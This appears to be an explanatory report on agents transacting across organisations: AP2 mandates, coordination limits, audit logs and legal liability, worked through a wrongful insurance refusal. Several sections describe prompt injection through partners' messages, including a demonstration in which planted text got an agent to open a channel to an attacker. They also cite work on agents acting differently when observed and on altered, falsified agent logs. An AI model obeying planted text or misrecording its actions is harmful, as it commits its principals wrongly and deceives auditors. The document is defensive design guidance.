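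AP2 recommends giving a buying agent's mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the example mandate in its documentation lasts one hour. The specification contains no step for revoking a mandate early, so an hour-long mandate with a $20,000 limit, signed at 9.00, would still pass the merchant's checks at 9.40.

Another weakness is that AP2 relies on the shopping agent's side to prevent double spending. The agent must not create overlapping mandates until it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes single-use codes tied to the circumstances of each purchase, so that the receiving side can detect a repeat. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that this adds about 3.8 milliseconds.

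Mandates also have a narrow scope. AP2 covers payments, so the clinic's insurer could not use it to sign a promise of cover. AP2's designers say its authorization model could apply more widely, but the current version does not cover one agent delegating to another. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, mandates apply only if both the business and the platform declare support for them, according to the protocol's *AP2 Mandates*. Two companies that have arranged only to exchange text therefore can't rely on mandates.

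Standards for card payments are at an earlier stage. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for purchases by agents. The framework is meant to show the parties to a payment what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, wrote in September that it remains unresolved who or what is on the other end of an agent's transaction.

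### When a partner's text works as an instruction

An agent with a valid credential can still make the wrong commitment because of a prompt injection, an instruction planted in something it reads. Signatures don't prevent this. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 enforces cryptographic correctness but does not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy.

Most software keeps commands and data apart. If a customer types "delete all records" into a comment box, a properly written database only stores the words. A language model, however, receives its principal's instructions, its partner's messages and the contents of files as one sequence of tokens, and all of them influence what it writes next. Labels can mark where each part came from, and training makes a model more likely to give priority to its principal. Testers can measure how often it does so, but software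 does not enforce it.

The agent also cannot ignore every request in a partner's message. When the insurer writes "please send the date of the last physiotherapy session", the clinic's agent should usually send it. The model has to distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

Binding actions should go through a separate program, here called a gate, that takes no instructions from messages. The agent can propose an order, but only the gate can place it.

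- The agent that reads partners' messages has no tool for paying or signing. It fills in a form with the partner, the item and the amount.
- The gate takes sensitive details from the principal's own records. A supplier's bank account, for example, comes from the approved supplier list and never from a message.
- The gate checks the partner's signature and the agent's current authority, and reserves the money.
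- Above a set amount, a person has to approve the order. The approval screen shows the values that the gate will act on, because the agent's summary of them could be wrong.

Network software should also block connections to any address that the organisation hasn't approved. Reid and colleagues recommend treating addresses supplied by a partner as "content rather than control". They describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security company, in which planted text led an agent to open a new chat channel and accept messages from an attacker's agent. A list of permitted connections would have blocked the channel regardless of the model's output.

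The gate limits the damage but can't ensure a good decision. Planted text could still lead the buying agent to choose a worse supplier for $9,900, which is within its limit. A lower limit reduces the possible loss but sends more orders to a person for review. If a company's agents place 400 orders a day and each review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 20 hours. A limit that sends only 5 per cent of orders for review reduces that to one hour.

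Agents sometimes ask for approval without being forced to. In a transcript in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a negotiating agent was authorised to pay up to $42. When the other side asked for $43, it consulted its user before exceeding the limit. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals, lists five duties taken from the law on human agents, including the duty to ask before exceeding one's authority. Such behaviour is welcome, but the gate should still enforce the limit.

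### Why another confirmation doesn't help

Even when both sides have the authority to make a deal, each may hesitate to act until it is sure the other will too. Suppose a manufacturer will cancel its old supplier only if the new one has committed, and the new supplier will buy materials only if the manufacturer has committed. Either would lose money by acting alone, and messages between them sometimes get lost.

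Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. In the usual version, two generals on opposite hills can win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley. The first general proposes to attack at dawn. The second confirms but doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so the first confirms receiving it, and so on.

No number of confirmations can guarantee that both generals attack or neither does. Suppose some exchanges did guarantee this, and consider the shortest one that ends in an attack. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message gets lost, or the first would attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.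 The generals can be sure of attacking together only if they would attack without exchanging any messages.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained the problem in terms of knowledge in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). If *E*φ means that everyone involved knows φ, then φ is common knowledge when

*C*φ = *E*φ ∧ *EE*φ ∧ *EEE*φ ∧ …

Halpern and Moses proved that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They also proved that messages can't create common knowledge if they may get lost. Each message that arrives adds at most one more level of knowledge, so no finite exchange produces them all. Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem either if there is no limit on how long a message may take.

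Adding more confirmations does little to reduce the chance that only one side acts. Suppose 1 per cent of messages get lost, and each side acts once it has received every message it expects. If any message before the last gets lost, the exchange stops and neither side acts. If the last one gets lost, its sender acts alone. The chance of this is 1 per cent with a single message and 0.91 per cent (0.99⁹ × 0.01) with ten alternating messages. Sending the last message three times cuts the chance to about one in a million if losses are independent, although a network failure could stop all three copies.

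### What practical systems do instead

Commercial systems manage without common knowledge. They accept that two companies' records will sometimes disagree, and make the disagreement short and cheap to repair.

First, the parties can agree that one record decides whether an order counts. For example, a supplier's offer might be open until noon on Friday, and an order counts only if the supplier's software records it by then. A buyer that receives no reply can check whether the order was recorded. In *New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations* (2014), each offer is valid for a set period and can lapse automatically if the other side doesn't answer in time. Once the other side has registered for an offer, the supplier pays a penalty for withdrawing it early.

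A buyer that receives no reply should also be able to send the order again safely. It can't tell whether the order or the reply got lost, so it may be repeating an order the supplier has already accepted. If both copies of the order have the same number, the supplier's software can return the original result instead of shipping the goods twice. Software rather than the model should create that number, because if a model invented a new one for the second attempt, it would create a second order.

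Some mismatches will remain, so the companies should compare their records regularly. A program can match the two sets of records by order number each night and report any order that appears in only one set or has different amounts or statuses.

Finally, a cancellation period gives people time to correct any mismatch the comparison finds. Reid and colleagues recommend one for high-value commitments, along with a named arbitrator and rules on evidence, but note that such remedies work only at human speed. The period has to be longer than the interval between comparisons. If the companies compare their records every 24 hours, a 12-hour cancellation period may end before anyone discovers a mismatch.

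### Whether language models reach agreement

These methods preserve an agreement once the agents have reached one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents can reach one, using a task that should be easy. Each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one of these numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer a particular number, no messages got lost, and every agent saw every proposal. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

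Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 trials with no malicious agents, and groups reached a valid agreement in 41.6 per cent of them. The rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. Merely warning the agents that some participants might be malicious reduced Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Most failures were timeouts, not agreements on a wrong number. When the researchers added agents instructed to disrupt the group, the disruptive agents also mainly prevented agreement and rarely produced an invalid one.

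Both were small models from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the models that companies use in late 2026. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) still found large differences between models, and most of the open-source ones reached consensus less often than people did.

Agents seem to converge on opinions more easily than on exact decisions. In 315 experiments, *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents' views moved closer together over several rounds of conversation. They converged more when the prompts specified how much weight each agent should give to its own view. But two agents can have similar views on a fair price and still record different amounts. Agreement may also be temporary. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that a majority answer can disappear because agents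 keep revising their answers.

Ordinary software can settle an agreement better than an exchange of messages between agents can. If every agent submits its number and a program picks the lowest, the group agrees after one round. Two companies' agents can negotiate in free text, but software should compare the final terms field by field, and both sides should sign them. After that, only a signed amendment should be able to change the terms, whatever the agents write to each other.

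Dishonest participants make agreement harder even for ordinary programs. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) cites a classical result that *N* participants, of whom *B* misbehave, can be sure of agreeing only if *N* is at least 3*B* + 1, so one dishonest participant could prevent three organisations from agreeing. The rule applies when participants can lie about what others told them. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that signed messages remove this limit. In the 2026 paper's experiments, language-model agents sometimes failed to agree even when there were enough honest participants for a standard algorithm to succeed.

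### Commitments instead of beliefs

Signed terms are useful only if both sides know what signing them does. The older agent languages KQML and FIPA ACL defined messages by what the sender believed and intended. Under FIPA's rules, agent *i* may "inform" agent *j* of φ only if

*B*ᵢφ ∧ ¬*B*ᵢ(*j* already has a view on φ)

The sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. This rules out lying, but an outsider can't enforce it without knowing what the sender believes. Michael Wooldridge described the difficulty in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998). Testing whether an agent follows the rules requires working out its beliefs from its program, and there is no general method for doing that. A company's partners usually can't see the program anyway.

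Language models make the problem worse because even an agent's owner has no list of its beliefs to inspect. Bădică and colleagues describe how older knowledge-based systems kept explicit facts that their developers could read and edit. A language model's knowledge is spread across its numerical weights, and a fact in a prompt affects only the current conversation.

In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), Munindar Singh argued that the meaning of messages should be public. An offer, for example, creates a commitment that everyone involved can observe, whatever the sender was thinking. Later work in this tradition writes commitments in the form

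*C*(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

An offer of pumps might create the commitment *C*(supplier, buyer, the buyer pays $9,500 by 1 June, the supplier delivers 40 pumps by 15 June). When the buyer pays, the supplier owes the delivery unconditionally. The supplier then fulfils the commitment by delivering on time or breaks it by missing the deadline. A program can determine which has happened from the payment and delivery records if both companies mean the same thing by "delivers", but it can't determine from this whether a court would enforce the deal.

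This approach suits agents built on language models because it doesn't require access to their reasoning. A signed order and a signed receipt are evidence of a commitment even if neither agent can explain why it agreed. These documents don't show that the supplier has 40 pumps, so a buyer that needs to know has to check separately.

### Proving that no agent waits forever

A deal can also fail because the messages come in an unworkable order. In a deadlock, each agent waits for a message that none of the others will send. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, show how to rule this out in advance. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message, with time running downwards. This one shows a variant of the clinic prototype in which the specialist replies directly to the clinic:

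```
Clinic                    Insurer                  Specialist
  |                          |                          |
  |-------- inquiry -------->|                          |
  |                          | [model: opinion needed?] |
  |<------- yes or no -------|------- yes or no ------->|
  |                          |                          |
  |................... only if yes .....................|
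  |                          |---- medical account ---->|
  |                          |                          | [model: write opinion]
  |<--------------------- opinion ----------------------|
  |.....................................................|
  |                          |                          |
  |<----- plan's terms ------|                          |
  | [model: combine]         |                          |
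```

The "yes or no" messages prevent the deadlock. Without them, the clinic wouldn't know whether to expect an opinion, and it could wait forever for one if the insurer had decided not to consult the specialist.

The method requires the designer to write the whole workflow as one program and name the participant that makes each decision. Software then derives a separate program for each participant and adds the messages that announce the decisions. It assumes nothing about how a language model reaches its answer, only that the answer is of a known type, such as yes or no. The derived programs work whichever permitted answer the model gives.

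Bollig and colleagues define a set of programs as deadlock-free if every partial run can continue to completion. They prove that the derived programs always have this property, first for single messages and model calls, then for whole workflows. The hardest case is a workflow with two stages, because one participant may start the second while another is still in the first. Their central lemma is that the first stage can always finish without conflicting with work already under way in the second. They checked all their results with the proof assistant Lean.

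The same method can protect a binding action. If the workflow puts a person's approval before a payment, the programs derived from it keep that order whatever messages a model sends.

The guarantee holds only if every organisation runs the program derived for it, so they must agree on the workflow first. Every loop must also end and every model call must return, although Bollig and colleagues plan to add timeouts. The proof assumes that each sender's messages arrive in the order they were sent and that none get lost. Over an unreliable network, the organisations still need deadlines and safe retries.

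The proof also doesn't show that anything the models write is true. In one of the paper's examples, two models exchange views on a diagnosis until they agree. If they haven't agreed after a maximum number of rounds, the answer is "unknown". The workflow can't get stuck waiting for a message, but both models may agree on the wrong diagnosis. In a small experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to write workflows that would divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators. All ten workflows passed the checks and ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied a rule about division by zero and returned −10 instead of 0.

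## Keeping records and assigning responsibility

A workflow can finish and still give the wrong answer, and someone then has to find out whose mistake caused it. If three organisations took part, each holds only some of the evidence.

### A wrongful refusal

Suppose a patient has Plan A, which covers a knee injection only if she has had six weeks of physiotherapy and simple painkillers have failed. She had one session a week from 2 March to 17 April, seven weeks in all, and painkillers did not help, so the plan covers the injection.

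On 20 April the clinic's agent writes to the insurer's agent that the patient "has had regular physiotherapy this spring" and that painkillers have failed. The insurer's agent tells the specialist's agent that she "has started physiotherapy". The specialist's agent replies that an injection is appropriate once she has completed a course of physiotherapy. The insurer's agent then refuses cover on the ground that she has not met the physiotherapy requirement.

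| Party | What its records show | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | The seven sessions, the message it sent and the refusal | The rule, and what the insurer's agent told the specialist's |
| Insurer | The clinic's message, the rule, both messages exchanged with the specialist and the refusal | The dates of the sessions, and the specialist's guidance |
| Specialist | The insurer's account, the guidance and the opinion | The clinic's wording, the plan and the patient's identity |
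| Patient | The policy she bought and the refusal | Every message between the agents |

None of these records shows whether she attended the sessions, which only the physiotherapist can confirm. They also don't show what the insurer's staff meant by "six weeks of physiotherapy" when they wrote the rule, or why a model produced the word "started".

An investigator can still separate the four likely faults by comparing the right pairs of records:

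| Possible fault | Comparison that reveals it | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad summary | The patient's file against the clinic's message | Clinic |
| Bad reading | The clinic's message against the insurer's account and the values it used | Insurer |
| Bad rule table | The rule the software looked up against the policy | Insurer, or the patient if she learns the rule |
| Bad guideline | The guidance the specialist's agent used against the current published version | Specialist |

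Almost every comparison needs records that only one organisation holds. Each organisation can therefore check itself but not the others, and one that discovers its own mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it.

In this case the rule table and the guidance are correct, but the comparisons show two other faults. The clinic's agent left out how long the treatment lasted. The insurer's agent changed "has had" to "has started" and refused cover without asking about the missing duration.

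### Why the messages alone cannot settle it

The clinic can argue that its sentence was true, that "has had regular physiotherapy" describes treatment, not a plan, and that an insurer in doubt should ask. The insurer can reply that on 20 April "this spring" could mean anything from two sessions to seven weeks. Its rule requires six weeks, and the message did not show that the patient had completed them.

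Both readings fit the words, so reading the messages more closely will not show which was meant. The meaning of "conservative management" is similarly unclear in the prototype's printed exchange.

An agreement made beforehand could settle which organisation is at fault. The clinic is at fault if the agreement requires every inquiry to state the number of weeks, and the insurer is at fault if it must ask for any missing fact before refusing. If the agreement contains both rules, both organisations are at fault.

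### When several faults contribute

Automated tools for reading agents' logs usually try to identify one agent at fault, and they have not been good at it. On Who&When, a collection of failure logs from multi-agent systems, the best of the original methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites these results and proposes a method that can assign responsibility to several parties. The method uses four questions from the law of negligence: what duty each party had, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach changed the outcome, and what harm followed.

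To answer the third question, the method looks for the smallest set of actions *X* that would have averted the outcome if they had been different. It may hold a further set *W* at its actual values during the test. Each party with an action in *X* receives a degree of responsibility

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

where the bars stand for the number of actions in each set. In the refusal above, the patient would have got her injection if the clinic had written "seven weeks", and also if the insurer's agent had asked. Changing either action alone is enough, so both organisations have a degree of 1.

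Suppose instead that the clinic's agent wrongly wrote "three weeks" and the specialist's agent used outdated guidance that ruled out injections. Either error alone would have led to a refusal, so the smallest set of corrections that would have changed the outcome includes both. The clinic and the specialist therefore each have a degree of responsibility of ½. These degrees need not add up to 1, because they measure how far the outcome depended on each party, not each party's share of the cost.

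Treating breach and causation as separate questions also protects a party that only passed on a mistake. In the original dispute, the specialist's agent applied the right guidance to the account it received. Its opinion contributed to the refusal, but the agent breached no duty.

Du and Chen confirm each finding by running the case again with the action changed. An exact repeat requires fixed models and settings, so when a supplier hosts the model, the result is only a rate measured over many runs. The method also cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel, such as a phone call between two employees. Du and Chen tested it on arithmetic problems and incidents based on robot accidents, so nobody has yet shown that it works on a dispute between a clinic and an insurer.

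### Three tiers of governance

Such an investigation is much easier when one organisation controls everything. In the framework the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's government in August 2026, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Who could investigate a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
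| Singular governance | One organisation, for all the agents | It knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, through an agreement and shared infrastructure | The agreement, or a platform that mediates | All of them together, if the agreement provides for it |
| Open environments | Nobody with authority over all the agents | Verification, or none | Each organisation, from its own logs |

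An agent's tier depends on where its organisation chooses to deploy it, regardless of its technical abilities. Each tier adds to the risks of the one before, and more of the controls depend on other organisations. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent in an open environment as a possible adversary. When they consulted companies in mid-2026, deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, even within one business.

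The clinic, the insurer and the specialist need federated governance. Access keys let them communicate, but they also need to agree on vocabulary, evidence and how to handle disputes.

Without shared infrastructure, the organisations are likely to hold separate records that nobody can join, which Reid and colleagues call a broken attribution chain. The specialist's log deliberately contains no patient reference. If the insurer's agent sent 40 knee inquiries that morning, the specialist may be unable to tell which opinion belongs to this patient. A random case number in every message would solve this without revealing who she is. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes shared identifiers and event formats, so that organisations can trace a system's history across their boundaries within contractual and privacy limits.

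Joining the records does not always identify a cause. Reid and colleagues note that the decisive step may be hard to recognise even in a complete record, or that there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. They therefore recommend naming in advance the people responsible for each part of the system.

Their main controls establish different things:

| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost in confidentiality |
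|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity for each agent | Which organisation's agent acted | Whether its message was true | Partners learn which agents handle which cases |
| Records signed by each organisation | That the organisation vouched for this account | Whether the events happened | Low until a dispute, because the records can stay where they are |
| Shared tamper-evident log | That nobody has changed an entry unnoticed | Whether the entries are true and complete | High if it contains messages, low if it contains only hashes |
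| Dispute clause | Whose interpretation prevails, or who decides | What the agents did | Each side reveals its definitions and may have to open its files to an arbitrator |

A shared log of hashes lets the organisations prove later which text they exchanged without putting that text in the log. But a short message such as a verdict has only a few likely wordings, so anyone who can read the log could hash each one and look for a match. Software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each message before hashing it, and storing the number with the message.

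### Logs need a second writer

Tamper-evident logs often use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. The chain can reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was accurate when it was written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering a coding agent's harness so that it left a model reply out of the log in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

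Records can be false by accident. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, rejected replies that contained several tool calls and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with one model, and the logs looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

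Reading the log carefully did not make up for this. Three language models given the log named the underlying fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs. When the researchers altered one item in a log, the most accurate reader noticed about half the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the clean logs. By majority judgement, human readers noticed 37 per cent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the clean logs.

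A second record worked far better. The researchers kept their own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model and compared it with the harness's log. In one set of runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

When two organisations exchange messages, each can keep its own record. If the clinic's copy of the inquiry differs from the insurer's, one of them is faulty or falsified. The clinic's signature on the insurer's copy prevents the clinic from denying what it sent, and a receipt signed by the insurer prevents the insurer from denying that the inquiry arrived.

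Within each organisation, usually only one party writes the records. If the clinic's agent replies that the file contains no treatment dates, the insurer cannot tell a mistake from a lie without logs from the agent's own environment, such as those that Shekkizhar and colleagues had. A recording service like the one Ghosh proposes could keep a second record, preferably controlled by someone other than the team that runs the agent. The model's supplier may also store a copy of each call, although this leaves patient data in one more place.

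### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

If someone later asks the insurer's agent why it refused, the model has no record of the computation that produced the refusal. It generates a plausible explanation from the saved conversation, the same evidence any other reader would have. That explanation might cite the physiotherapy requirement even if the specialist's opinion had made the difference.

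The chain of thought, the text that many models write before answering, is better evidence because it comes before the decision and can influence it. Reid and colleagues point out that it may not match the strategy the model follows, but they still consider it one of the best tools for understanding the context of a decision. It is therefore worth keeping where the supplier makes it available, though an investigator should test what it suggests.

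Automated investigators can easily give an agent's own words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked their three model readers which of the passages the models had cited were based on something other than the agent's account. The models overstated the share of such passages by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Rerunning the case with a changed input provides stronger evidence. If the insurer's agent refuses cover in 92 of 100 runs with the original message, but in 4 of 100 with "seven weeks" added, the omission made a large difference, whatever reason the agent gives. The test needs the same model, instructions and tools, so an investigator should run it before the supplier retires the model. Each organisation can rerun its own part of the case, so they don't have to pool their files.

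### Who answers in law

The patient will usually complain to the insurer, since it refused her claim. Courts have given little support to the idea that a company can blame its software. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking, but the airline's policy did not allow this once he had travelled. Air Canada suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

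Records helped to decide the case. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on contract terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline.

The decision does not bind other courts, and National Magazine remarked that small claims courts probably won't write the rules on AI and corporate liability. A higher-profile ruling followed on 9 June 2026, when the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times,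 *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

Both cases concern a company's public statements to someone outside the company, so they are more useful for supporting the patient's claim against the insurer than for deciding how the insurer and the clinic should divide the cost. Part of the test in *Moffatt* was whether the passenger reasonably relied on the chatbot, and a court may expect more checking from an insurer than from a grieving passenger.

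The law on contracts between agents is more settled. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted the uniform act on which Michigan's is based. Michigan's act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. Ordinary contract law still applies, so an order that states no quantity may be unenforceable.

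The UN's commission on international trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Its text, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, has legal force only where a country enacts it. It sets out these rules:

- The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated action is. Without one, the action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose.
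- An unexpected result is not, on its own, a reason to deny that the action belongs to that party.
- Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if it knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.
- Using an automated system does not excuse a party from breaking a legal rule.

For example, if a supplier's agent offers pumps worth $9,500 for $95, the optional article could stop the buyer from insisting on the deal, because the low price is a sign of a mistake. The clinic would have no such sign if a refusal of cover looked normal.

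EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, so the patient could not use it to recover the price of the injection. She might have a claim if the delay injured her and she could link the injury to a defect in the software. If the manufacturer fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

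Data protection law applies more directly to the refusal. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision uses health data, the insurer generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. Where consent or a contract permits an automated decision, she can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. If several organisations are responsible for the same unlawful processing, she can claim the full compensation from any of them, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares.

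In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a specialist's automated opinion that the insurer always follows, if the specialist handles personal data.

The EU's AI Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to follow the provider's instructions for high-risk systems, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and decisions by public authorities on access to healthcare. A private insurer's decision on one claim does not clearly fall under either. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest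 for systems on this list, so deployers should confirm which date applies to them.

A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The duty helps a patient who talks to an agent but does little to resolve a dispute between the owners of two agents.

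### Sender, recipient or contract

Once the patient has her treatment or compensation, the organisations still have to decide who pays. One view is that the sender should bear the loss, because the clinic holds the file and can check its own message more easily than anyone else. Heaton cites the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that would be responsible for an employee's misleading summary should also be responsible for one written by its software.

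But the clinic may not know which fact the insurer's rule depends on. If it has to pay for every omission, it will protect itself by sending the whole file, which harms the patient's privacy, or by attaching a disclaimer to every sentence, which makes the message less useful.

The opposite view is that the organisation that relied on the message should bear the loss. The insurer knows its rule and what is at stake, and can ask a question before it refuses. This works well for visible gaps such as the missing number of weeks. It is much harsher when the clinic writes "three weeks" instead of "seven", because the insurer has no reason to doubt the figure and no access to the file.

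A contract can use this distinction to assign responsibility. The clinic would be responsible for the values it states. The insurer would be responsible for asking about missing values, passing facts on accurately, and its rule table. The specialist would be responsible for using current guidance. In the original dispute, the clinic and the insurer would share the cost if the contract also required the clinic to state the number of weeks.

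The contract should also let the arbitrator assume that, if an organisation cannot produce a record it agreed to keep, the record would have counted against it. This would copy the inference in *Moffatt* and remove much of the benefit of hiding a mistake.

A large insurer may use such a contract to push most of the risk onto a small clinic, and no contract between the organisations can take away the patient's legal rights. Contracts are still the best of the three approaches for dividing losses between organisations, because each organisation then pays for the errors it could have prevented.

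### The minimum record for each exchange

The record should make each of the four comparisons possible without copying every organisation's files into one place.

| What to keep | Who keeps it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A random case number, the message's number and the number of the message it answers | Every organisation involved | Which records belong together |
| The exact text and fields, with the sender's signature | Sender and recipient | What the sender wrote |
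| The times of sending and receipt, with a signed receipt | Sender and recipient | Whether and when the message arrived |
| The agent, its principal, and the versions of its model, instructions and harness | The organisation that runs the agent | Who acted, and how to repeat the case |
| The file entries that the agent read, as they stood then | The organisation that holds the file | Whether the summary was accurate |
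| The values taken from the message and used in the decision | Recipient | Whether the recipient read it correctly |
| The rule or guidance applied, with its version | The organisation that applied it | Whether it was the right one |
| Any restriction on use | Sender and recipient | Whether the recipient was allowed to use or pass on the fact |
| The result, and the name of anyone who approved it | The organisation that decided | Who made the decision |

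Several of these fields appear in UpFormat, a message format that Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich propose in *From Black Box to Data Contract* but have not yet evaluated. Each message has its own number, a thread number and the number of its parent message. It also has a status, such as "completed" or "needs a human decision", which ordinary code sets from the model's structured output. An investigator can then follow the case without guessing from the prose whether an agent had finished.

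The log should also note whether software copied a passage or a model rewrote it, so that an investigator can skip the exact copies and start with the rewrites. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies lossy rewriting as one of three ways information goes wrong when it moves between an agent's stores, along with admitting unchecked content and restoring a saved state incompletely.

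Keeping such records need not slow the agents much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Storage is harder because the logs contain health data. The organisations should keep the full texts under their own access controls, share only the protected hashes, and agree on a deletion date that allows time for complaints and legal claims.

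The clinic, the insurer and the specialist should also test whether their records are good enough. Reid and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to reconstruct completed cases, and measuring how accurately and quickly they do it. Another test could be to plant one fault in an invented case, such as a rule table that requires eight weeks instead of six, and ask someone who does not know where it is to find it using the records.
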